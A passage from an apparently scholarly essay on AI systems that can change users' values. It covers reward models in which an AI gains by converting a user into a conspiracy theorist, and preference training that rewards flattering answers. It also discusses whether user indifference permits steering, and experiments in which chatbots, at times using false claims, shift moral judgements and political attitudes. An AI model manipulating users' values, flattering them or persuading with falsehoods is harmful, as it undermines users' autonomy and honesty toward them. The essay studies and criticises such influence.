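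*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of such cases. AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. The paper adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

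Their main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. Over two steps, exposing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, exposing him earns 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. So an AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

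Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with a single irreversible change in the person. If her average reward after the change is higher than it could ever be without the change, an AI that maximises her current scores will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. This holds however large the initial loss is. If the student scored the first evening of videos at −1,000, a gain of 3 points on every later evening would still make up for it in under a year.

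Designers could protect Bob by making the AI plan only one step ahead, but this would encourage clickbait, which attracts clicks now and makes users distrust the recommendations later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Eight definitions of alignment

They then compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise. The table applies each to two evenings of the student's life, assuming that the push changes her ratings after the first evening and that they would otherwise have stayed the same. Studying on both evenings scores 12 by her first ratings.

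| Definition | Ratings that count | Does the AI push videos? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes, 13 against 12 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Yes, 18 against 12 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No, 8 against 12 | Can lock in her first ratings |
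| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | No, 8 against 12 | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step at a time | No, 4 against 6 | Still encourages clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
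| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | No | Often allows only inaction |

With the labels swapped, another user rates videos 6 and study 4, and with some encouragement would come to rate them 2 and 9. The numbers are the same, so a definition that stops the AI from steering the student toward videos also stops it from encouraging this user to study, even if she would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Diana, who is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but would be glad of the nudge once she was exercising. Mathematically, her case is identical to Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, so no rule based only on the numbers can satisfy them in both cases.

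One could object that the cases look identical only because the model leaves out people's wishes about their own preferences. Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, whereas Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, and they suggest adding a way to do so. This would help with people who have such wishes, but many users of the food assistant have no wishes about how much they care about hens.

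Several of the definitions also fail in less obvious ways. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can give an AI a reason to influence him, even though it seems to remove any such reason. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he becomes. Final reward resembles the way companies commonly train chatbots, in which people read two answers and say which they prefer. Because they judge after reading, an answer that flatters them or hides its faults can win. Idealised values of the kind Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate are a form of privileged reward.

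ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have, and then rules out any policy that another permitted one improves on. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only inaction qualifies. Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice too. That seems likely where a person's possible preferences conflict sharply, but an assistant could still help with anything the person would want under all of them, such as finding the cheapest eggs.

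The comparison shows that, in at least some cases, each of the eight definitions either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. It doesn't rule out a better definition. In the model, any change in how a person evaluates things counts as a change in θ, even if it comes from learning a fact, so the model doesn't separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their results, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

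### A goal that the system can move

An AI that has to satisfy a person's values normally has a definite goal, even if it takes a long time to find out what those values are. But if it can also change them, it can satisfy them in more than one way. An assistant could help a keen student study or show videos to a keen viewer, and it has some influence over which of these its user becomes. Learning more about the user wouldn't settle which outcome to aim for, since Carroll and colleagues' model already assumes complete knowledge of her possible ratings and of how each action would affect them. They prove that once somebody has decided how to score a whole history of states and preferences, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed goal, but the proof doesn't determine which way of scoring to choose.

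The assistant's goal is only partly undetermined, because a user would rate some options higher than others however her values changed. For example, she will probably want accurate prices whether she studies or watches videos. The problem is also smaller when the assistant has less influence over her, because it has fewer ways to change her and so less choice about what to aim for.

The trust trap in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* comes from a later model of how an assistant influences its user. At each step, the assistant's estimate of her values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her actual values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the estimate. If her values change by one unit before the estimate adjusts, and nothing else affects her, these rules imply that she will end up keeping λ/(λ + α) of the change. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, she keeps a third.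 If the assistant learned eight times as fast (λ = 0.8), she would keep four-fifths.

These numbers are illustrative, and the full model also includes the influence of neighbours, feedback from society and random exploration. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* recommends assistants that adapt as people change, which would hold a user back less when she is changing for her own reasons. But an assistant that adapts quickly would also adapt to the student's new habit of watching videos, no matter who had pushed them on her.

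### Comparing people with how they would have been

Designers could penalise a system for moving people's values away from where they would have gone without it. Carroll and colleagues proposed something like this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Ideally, they would have compared a user's preferences with those she would develop if she knew everything and had full control over how they changed. Since nobody can observe those preferences, they used the ones she would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. The penalty grows as a system moves her preferences further from these.

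A random recommender still has to pick from a catalogue. If nine recipes in ten contain meat, it will mostly show meat recipes, and a system that made half its suggestions vegetarian could be penalised for any change this caused. The people who stock the catalogue would then be setting the baseline, possibly without realising it. However, existing systems in effect don't penalise changing people's preferences at all, so even an imperfect penalty may well be an improvement.

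Other baselines raise the same question of who chooses. Without the food assistant, a user might have learned to cook from her mother, a magazine or a rival company's assistant, and each would have influenced her differently. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor. That comparison is sensible for arithmetic, but parents who disagree about religion or meat would choose very different tutors.

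Estimating what people would have valued without AI may also become harder. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as models describe a culture more precisely, they become worse at predicting how it will change, because the same kind of model is increasingly changing it. This claim is theoretical, but in practice, after ten years, a user's friends, teachers and newspapers will have used assistants too, so subtracting her own assistant's influence won't show what she would have been like in a world without assistants.

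Even an accurate baseline could be a bad one. A gambler may go on wanting to gamble if left alone, and an assistant that helped him stop would depart further from the baseline than one that ignored the problem. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Somebody then has to decide which preferences belong on that list, and people would disagree about some of them, such as the desire to eat chicken.

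### Regulating the path of change

Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how preferences change over time instead of trying to prevent AI from affecting them. They distinguish a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and represent her beliefs separately. They also separate what the AI does from how its designers present options and ask for input, which makes it easier to tell whether the training or the design caused an effect.

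In one proposed framework, the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits. It must not create too much conflict between her wants and her deeper commitments, and she must not later strongly regret the path. The framework caps how far and how fast the AI may move her from a baseline. The AI must not increase factual errors that affect her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

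The rule against regret doesn't protect the student, since she now rates videos 9 and has no complaint. The rule about factual errors doesn't help either if the assistant told her nothing false. The rule against inner conflict might help if she still thinks of herself as a future doctor and feels bad about every evening she wastes. That gives it an advantage over a single rating for each activity. But if the assistant also weakened her ambition to become a doctor, the conflict would disappear and the assistant would satisfy the rule.

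That leaves the cap on influence. Her rating of study fell by 4 and her rating of videos rose by 5, which adds up to 9 points. A cap of 5 would forbid this change and a cap of 10 would allow it, and the same is true of the other user's welcome move towards study. In Kanwal and Tran's version, the total also adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a permanent one-point shift uses as much of the allowance over nine evenings as a nine-point craze that lasts one evening. The separate limit at each step could rule out the craze, but the total still counts heavily against lasting changes, including good ones.

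Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They say that these choices involve moral commitments as well as facts, and their framework would at least require a company to write them down. But it doesn't settle who should make these choices, and a company that set its own limits could approve almost any path. They also suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on agreement about the ideal path.

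### What "neutral" can still mean

Kanwal and Tran claim that systems that structure interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others. This is true if "neutral" means having no effect on anyone, but people who ask for neutral AI usually want something less strict. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about bias and asked for impartial or objective AI.

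A company that promises not to influence its users' values could mean only that it doesn't intend to push them in any direction. It can fully keep this promise by never choosing a default for its effect on values. But the designers of a recommender that turns a user into a conspiracy theorist can meet the same standard, as long as they wanted only clicks. The promise is worth more if the company also tests for such effects and publishes what it finds. It then can't claim ignorance if it keeps a default that makes users callous, even if it never intended that effect.

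Neutrality can also mean treating different views equally. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat chicken, the assistant could present the main arguments on each side with equal care. Its designers would still have to decide which views to include, and whether equal treatment means equal space or space in proportion to the evidence. When the assistant raises the subject also matters. A balanced paragraph about slaughter under every chicken recipe would favour neither side, but it would make users think about slaughter much more often. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots also had no side to favour, but they still affected what people gave weight to.

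A company could instead try to influence users' values as little as possible, which it can do even if zero influence is impossible. For example, it could test two versions of the assistant and release the one that changes users' values less, compared with a baseline it has made public. But this approach favours the values people already have, wherever they got them, and may be a reason not to tell users things they would have wanted to know.

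These aims can conflict. For the user who asks about eating chicken, a balanced answer treats both sides fairly but may change her mind, whereas a refusal would probably influence her less. Designers can choose either response without intending to push her toward a particular view. If they call the assistant neutral, they should say which aim they mean, because a user who wanted a fair hearing for both sides could reasonably complain about a refusal.

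## Whether indifference permits influence

A company that can't avoid influencing its users' values still has to decide whether to steer them on purpose, and it might defend doing so by saying that users don't mind. Dai and Christiano discussed such indifference as an opportunity for designers. Turning it into a permission takes a further argument, which neither of them made:

1. Most people don't strongly care how their values will change.
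2. Influencing something that a person doesn't strongly care about doesn't wrong them.
3. So designers may influence how most people's values change.

The second step has some support in ordinary life. A guest who says he doesn't mind what's for dinner can hardly complain about getting soup. But he has thought about dinner and knows roughly what his host might serve, and the soup won't change what he likes to eat.

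### Four users who left the settings alone

Suppose the food assistant has a page where users can limit how much it may influence their values, and four users have never changed the settings.

Grace has never thought about how her values might change. Henry read the page, considered that he might end up caring more or less about animals, and decided that either would be fine. Irene would rather the assistant left her values alone, but the page takes forty minutes to work through and she has children to put to bed. Jonas hopes his values will change. University changed him a great deal, he is glad it did, and he would hate to think he had stopped changing at 34.

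A company that looked only at the settings would count all four as indifferent. The claim that people don't strongly care is true of Henry, and true of Grace only in the sense that she has no view. Irene has a preference, but she didn't act on it, partly because the page was long and partly because she didn't feel strongly enough. Jonas may care a great deal about how his values change. He isn't aiming for particular values, but he wants any change to come from his own experience and from arguments he finds good.

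Christiano's impression that most people don't care about preventing drift could fit any mixture of these users. Psychologists haven't measured the mixture directly, but they have studied how much people expect to change and which parts of themselves they are reluctant to alter.

### How much people expect to change

People who expect their values to stay the same have little reason to wonder how they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for instance, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, so that both covered the same decade of life. People expected less change than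 those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still existed in those over 50.

A smaller study of 170 people suggested that such expectations affect decisions. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform the following week.

The gap could come from bad memories instead of bad predictions. Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, thought the effect would be more believable with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had such data for personality. In a separate sample of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. Among their own participants, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted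 change, which suggests that the error was in the predictions. They did not check this for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which the science journalist David Berreby reported. A person can expect to change without knowing which of her tastes will change. If each of five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing, the best guess about each is that it will stay the same, although there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. Ratings of values have the same problem, since someone who thinks a rating is as likely to rise as to fall may sensibly predict today's rating.

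Asking people directly how much they expect to change avoids this problem. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students to rate past and future change in their values from 1 to 7. British students rated the change at 5.10 for the past decade and 3.83 for the next. Chinese students in Macau rated the two periods almost equally, at 4.68 and 4.67. When the same students rated ten separate values, the two groups expected about equal change and differed mainly in how much past change they remembered. Guo and Spina attribute this difference to how distant the past feels, so memory may still explain part of the British gap.

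*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average across tests of personality, values and general knowledge, participants underestimated their future change by 0.72 standard deviations. Most of the error came from people whose scores fell, many of whom had predicted a rise. (For values, a fall meant that things had become less important to them.) Some of the measured change must be noise, because people rarely fill in a questionnaire the same way twice. The one measure that didn't fit the general pattern was a ten-item personality scale, which had also given more consistent answers than the five-item scale when other people took both twice within two weeks.

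Some people who expect little change may be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), young adults thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but expected no further increase. Earlier research had found that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off.

The largest recent study measured personality traits, which may behave differently from values. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that 887 Americans rated these traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly all of 20 other characteristics. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that the traits changed about as much as characteristics such as self-esteem and life satisfaction. The measure closest to a value was the importance of religion, and its average changed less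 in total between the ages of 15 and 90 than that of any of the other 31 measures. However, an average can stay the same while individuals change, if some people become more religious and others less.

Many people, at least in Western countries, therefore probably underestimate how much their values will change. The size of the error is uncertain, and none of these studies asked people to imagine years of daily conversation with an AI. Still, the evidence weakens the argument from indifference. If a homeowner doesn't buy flood insurance because he expects no flood, that doesn't show he wouldn't mind one. Similarly, if Henry pictured only small changes when he said that any change would be fine, he may still mind large ones.

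### What people are reluctant to change

People seem to mind much more when asked about a specific change, especially a moral one. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that healthy young people were far less willing to take pills to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people regard moral traits as the most essential part of a person's identity. Across five experiments, participants judged that changes to moral traits did more to make someone a different person than changes to memory or perception.

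These results concern large changes to broad traits. A user who would refuse a pill that altered her conscience might not mind caring slightly more about hens. People's reluctance to change fundamental traits also depends on wording. When Riis and his colleagues advertised a pill as enabling people to be who they already were, instead of making them more than that, people no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. People may therefore object more to losing themselves than to changing, and may accept a good deal of change if someone presents it as self-discovery.

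Surveys of what people want from AI point the same way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* surveyed 1,500 online workers in 75 countries and found that 18 per cent opposed AI that tries to influence users, while only 12 people favoured it. No other trait drew as much opposition, even though the question asked how an AI should behave and didn't mention influence. One respondent did want AI to encourage people "to care about others and all life in the world around us".

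The other 81 per cent didn't raise the subject, but the average answer was only 40 words long, so they may have included people like Irene as easily as people like Grace. Some objectors were mainly worried about bias, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. Someone who dislikes being pushed towards an opinion also may not care how her values develop over twenty years. The survey is better evidence that a sizeable minority objects to the method than that the majority is indifferent to the result.

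### What not minding covers

A man who doesn't care how his hair looks can still object if a stranger cuts it while he sleeps. Similarly, Henry doesn't mind whether he ends up caring about hens, but he might mind very much if the assistant got him there by lying, or by waiting until he was lonely. The claim that influencing what people don't care about doesn't wrong them is plausible only if it is limited to methods they would accept. This limit matters more for persuasion than for haircuts, because people often don't notice persuasion and so can't object to it afterwards.

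Henry's views at other ages may count too. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that rational choice should weigh a person's past, present and expected future values together. An assistant that learns only from what a user has wanted so far gives no weight to his future values. Suppose the assistant makes Henry callous, and at fifty he is ashamed of how he has lived since thirty. Pointing out that he didn't mind at thirty seems a poor answer to him. If he were delighted with his callousness instead, that wouldn't clear the company, since the same influence would have produced the delight. Later regret is therefore stronger evidence against an influence than later satisfaction is in its favour.

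Henry can also answer only for himself, and a change in his values affects others. If he stops caring about animals, it affects the hens he eats and perhaps the daughter who learns from him. If he starts caring, it affects the poultry farmer down the road. Someone convinced that hens suffer terribly could reply that their suffering justifies influencing Henry whether he minds or not. This may be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on his indifference, since it would apply just as much to a user who minded a great deal.

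Sometimes a person's situation causes their indifference. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people unconsciously adjust them to what they can get. He distinguished this from learning by experience, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses once the option becomes available, so the fox would eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch.

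After a year of not getting round to the settings, Irene might tell a survey that she never really minded. The company could test this by putting a single switch on the first screen. If she then turned the influence off, she had probably just given up on a settings page that was too long. The case against the company is stronger if the assistant has spent the year assuring her that everyone changes and that she needn't worry. The company would then be citing an attitude it had helped create as permission to create more of it.

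One objection to Elster's idea is that people adapt to almost everything they can't change. If we dismissed every adapted attitude, we would dismiss much of what people sincerely say and give more power to experts who claim to know what others would want if they were free. That would be a serious objection to a company that overruled Irene for her own good, but it doesn't apply to one that merely declines to treat her resignation as consent.

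### Children, who have no view yet

Defenders of the argument from indifference can point to upbringing. A three-year-old has no view about how her values should develop, yet her parents influence those values every day, and few people think this wrongs her. If having no view makes influence permissible in her case, perhaps it does in Grace's case too.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child's lack of a view does not entitle parents to shape the child however they like. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he wrote that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust until the child is old enough to use them. Parents can violate such a right now by closing off choices that the future adult should have made. One of his examples was Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling at about fourteen, which would prepare them poorly for most lives outside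 the community. Feinberg saw that parents partly create the adult whose choices they are protecting. He answered that children also help to shape themselves from an early age, and do so more as they grow.

Critics, including the philosopher Claudia Mills, reply that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child can't spend the same hours on both violin and football, and one who samples everything may never learn what it is like to be devoted to one thing. This seems right, but it is mainly an objection to keeping as many futures open as possible. It leaves in place a more modest duty not to close important ones, which a company could meet while still mentioning hens.

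Matthew Clayton goes further in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). He compares parents to a state, because both have power over people who never agreed to it and can't easily leave. He concludes that parents shouldn't enrol their children in a religion or any other view of the good life that reasonable people dispute. He thinks they may still teach a child about a religion, and that they should teach her to treat others justly.

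Many people find this far too strict. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that a close relationship requires parents to share something of themselves, including their enthusiasms, though they don't think it gives parents a general right to shape their children's values. Another reply is that every household has a way of life, so parents can't avoid enrolling their children in one. Clayton's defenders can answer that he objects to what parents aim at, and that family life also has effects parents don't aim at.

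These replies do little to justify the food assistant's influence. The company has no intimate relationship with 300 million people that would suffer if it kept its views on poultry to itself. Clayton's exception for justice may support it better, but people disagree about whether hens are owed justice. The comparison with parents also fails because Grace is an adult, so the company can ask her what she thinks about how her values develop. Parents can't ask a three-year-old that, and somebody has to bring the child up in the meantime.

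### Whether unwanted drift is the only loss

Dai also asked Christiano whether he believed that someone who doesn't care about averting drift loses nothing from it, but Christiano didn't answer. The question matters because if indifferent people can't lose anything through drift, it is hard to see how influencing them could harm them.

If there are moral truths, moving away from them can be a loss even if nobody minds. If people have idealised values, the loss depends on what they would want on reflection, and someone who is indifferent today might mind a great deal after thinking it over. The second answer seems to fit Christiano's usage, since he had explained that by "want" he meant an idealisation that was hard to define, rather than whatever a person wants at the moment.

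If there are no moral truths or idealised values, value drift can still be a loss by a person's present values, even if she has no opinion about drift. Suppose Grace loves her dog but has never considered whether she wants to go on loving him. She wants him fed and walked, and if she stopped caring about him, she might not feed or walk him. That would be a bad outcome by her present values. Most people care about something in this way, so they have a stake in how their values change even if they never think about it.

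The answer is different for things a person doesn't already value. If Grace doesn't care at all about hens, and there are no moral truths or idealised values, then never coming to care about them is no loss by her own standards. Coming to care about them might be no loss either, unless it crowds out something she does care about. In this narrow range of cases, Dai's suggestion that there is no loss is correct for Grace, although the hens may lose a great deal.

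### Whose indifference counts

Henry comes closest to giving the company permission. He has considered the question, and if he also has a realistic idea of what the assistant does and how far he might change, adding a line about farming to his recipes doesn't wrong him. His answer permits this, and his lack of strong feeling only explains why he gave it so readily. The answer doesn't cover methods nobody told him about or the interests of other people.

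Grace's lack of a view doesn't permit the company to do anything it couldn't do already. It may tell her true and relevant things, as it may tell anyone, but it can't treat her silence as support for a campaign. Irene has a reason to refuse, and a company that took her seriously would replace its forty-minute page with a switch. Jonas would enjoy a good argument about hens but would probably be furious to learn that the assistant had decided in advance what he should conclude.

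A company can't tell from unchanged settings which of these users it has. Even if nine in ten were like Henry, a default for 300 million people would reach 30 million who hadn't agreed to anything. The company could plainly ask each new user, which would also give people like Grace a reason to form a view. But it would have to word the question carefully. If Riis and his colleagues' results carry over from pills to software, more users will accept an offer to help them become who they really are than an offer to change what they care about, even when both describe the same feature.

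## How far chatbots can change moral judgements

How much a user gives up by agreeing to such an offer depends on how far an assistant can change her. Several recent experiments are relevant, but they measured different things, and a person's answers can change without her values changing.

A user might judge that a particular farmer did wrong by leaving his hens in a hot lorry. She might also hold an attitude on an issue, such as support for a ban on cages. She could change her mind about either without valuing the hens' welfare any less, for instance if she came to believe that the lorry had broken down or that the ban would raise the price of eggs. If that value changed, many of her judgements and attitudes should change too, including ones nobody had discussed with her. Researchers who only ask her about the same farmer again can't tell whether her value changed.

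### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured judgements about particular cases rather than values. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong and had them read eight one-sentence scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each scenario, they spent five minutes talking to a chatbot that replied in text.

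In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, a control chatbot discussed only neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for either at random if it was exactly 5, without ever revealing which way it was pushing. It argued for leniency by bringing up motives, pressure and missing information, and for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm and the other people affected. It argued for strictness with only 26 of the 47, so the table gives their average ratings separately.

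| What the chatbot did | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | the same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | the same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Argued for leniency | all 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | all 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Arguments for strictness moved ratings by about one and a quarter points on a nine-point scale, and arguments for leniency moved them by about half a point. People who had condemned an act still condemned it afterwards, but slightly less strongly.

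The effect sizes sound more dramatic. They are given as Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The range at follow-up is 1.038 to 2.069 in the abstract, but the top figure is 2.269 in the text, so one of them is presumably a slip. For a combined measure of movement in the chatbot's direction, the reported effect size is only 0.181 immediately after the conversation and 0.413 two weeks later. *d* can be calculated in several ways for repeated ratings. One common method, dividing the average change towards strictness by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings, gives about 0.95 at both times.

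Teng and colleagues claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The average ratings did move slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either case. The results are consistent with an effect that lasted without growing.

### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

A participant who gives the manager an 8 may be in a harsh mood, and will probably give a somewhat lower rating next time whatever happens in between. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, is a particular problem here because the chatbot argued for leniency when ratings were high and strictness when they were low, so chance would have tended to move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for. This doesn't show up in the control ratings as a whole, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting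 up would cancel out.

Teng and colleagues say they ruled out the problem. They split the control scenarios by first rating and found no significant change in either half five minutes later, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did change. That is fairly good evidence that the immediate effect was real. But over the next two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 also fell significantly, although nobody had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted, because the ratings it had lowered stayed where they were during this time. But this also means that the gap between those ratings and the control ratings had begun to narrow. The paper doesn't give averages for the split groups, so it isn't clear how much of the chatbot's effect on leniency was left after two weeks.

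The split doesn't address the possibility that participants moderated their judgements because they thought about the case for longer. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and five minutes of thinking about almost any act might move people the same way. Someone who had condemned the act might think of an excuse for it, and someone who had seen little wrong with it might think of a victim. The control conversations were about pets and similar subjects, so the experiment can't separate this effect from persuasion. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without trying to change anyone's judgement would have helped, as would one that pushed some participants towards the ends of the scale.

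The study by Teng and colleagues also didn't test persuasion by a human. They suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But that research used a different task, and a friend who argued about nepotism for five minutes might have been just as effective as the chatbot.

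The claim that participants didn't notice the influence is even weaker. Teng and colleagues inferred it because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is meant to change their minds and still like it, or find it no more convincing than the other one. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was meant to do.

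The sample was also small, young and drawn from one university, so the results may not hold for older people or other cultures. People in a pilot study had judged the scenarios moderately immoral, which left room for judgements to move in either direction. Nobody tested whether five minutes with a chatbot would change judgements about more extreme acts, such as torture, by as much.

Even if all the changes were real, they may not have been changes in values. A participant who hears that the manager may have been under pressure from his own boss might lower her rating while caring about fairness as much as before. The punishment ratings give some reason to doubt a deeper change. Arguments for leniency didn't significantly affect how much punishment people wanted, and arguments for strictness did so only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind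 of judgement and that the chatbot wasn't trying to change it. This is reasonable, but a change in someone's values should also affect judgements the chatbot didn't target. Asking participants about favouritism in new scenarios that the chatbot hadn't discussed would have been a better test.

### Attitudes, and how fast the changes fade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders, though on attitudes to political issues. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Agreement rose by about 13 points more after a conversation with AI than after a chat about a non-political topic. The corresponding increases were 4.7 points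 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It produced almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the groups the number of such claims was closely correlated with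 persuasiveness.

If so, much of the change may have come through beliefs. Someone who hears three dozen claims about immigration can change her mind about a policy without changing what she wants policy to achieve. This is more worrying because some of the claims were false, participants could hardly tell which, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A food assistant could probably change many users' opinions about a cage ban in the same way without making any of them care more about hens.

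Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but it ran far longer than Teng and colleagues' two weeks, and it suggests that an effect can look stable after two weeks and still be mostly gone within a year.

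An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved by about two points, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 and nobody else moved. The difference matters to someone worried about values, because a two-point shift in an opinion about a policy is probably trivial, whereas the few people who moved by 38 points may have changed something about themselves.

The remaining experiment measured behaviour. After talking with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Someone who had come to care more about distant children might be expected to give more the second time too, although £1 is a very small test of what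 a person cares about.

All these participants had a few conversations with a stranger, whereas a user of the food assistant may talk to it every day. Repetition could keep an attitude from fading or strengthen it, but users could also get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for further research.

### When the influence is in the suggestions

An assistant can also influence people while helping them write. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite earlier work by Maurice Jakesch and others, who found that people writing with an opinionated language model produced text that leaned towards the model's opinion. That alone may not mean their views changed, because a person in a hurry may accept a sentence she doesn't quite believe. But Sterling Williams-Ceci and others reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes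 on societal issues* (2026) that such assistants can change what users think. According to Teng and colleagues, attitudes in that study shifted even when users were explicitly warned about the bias.

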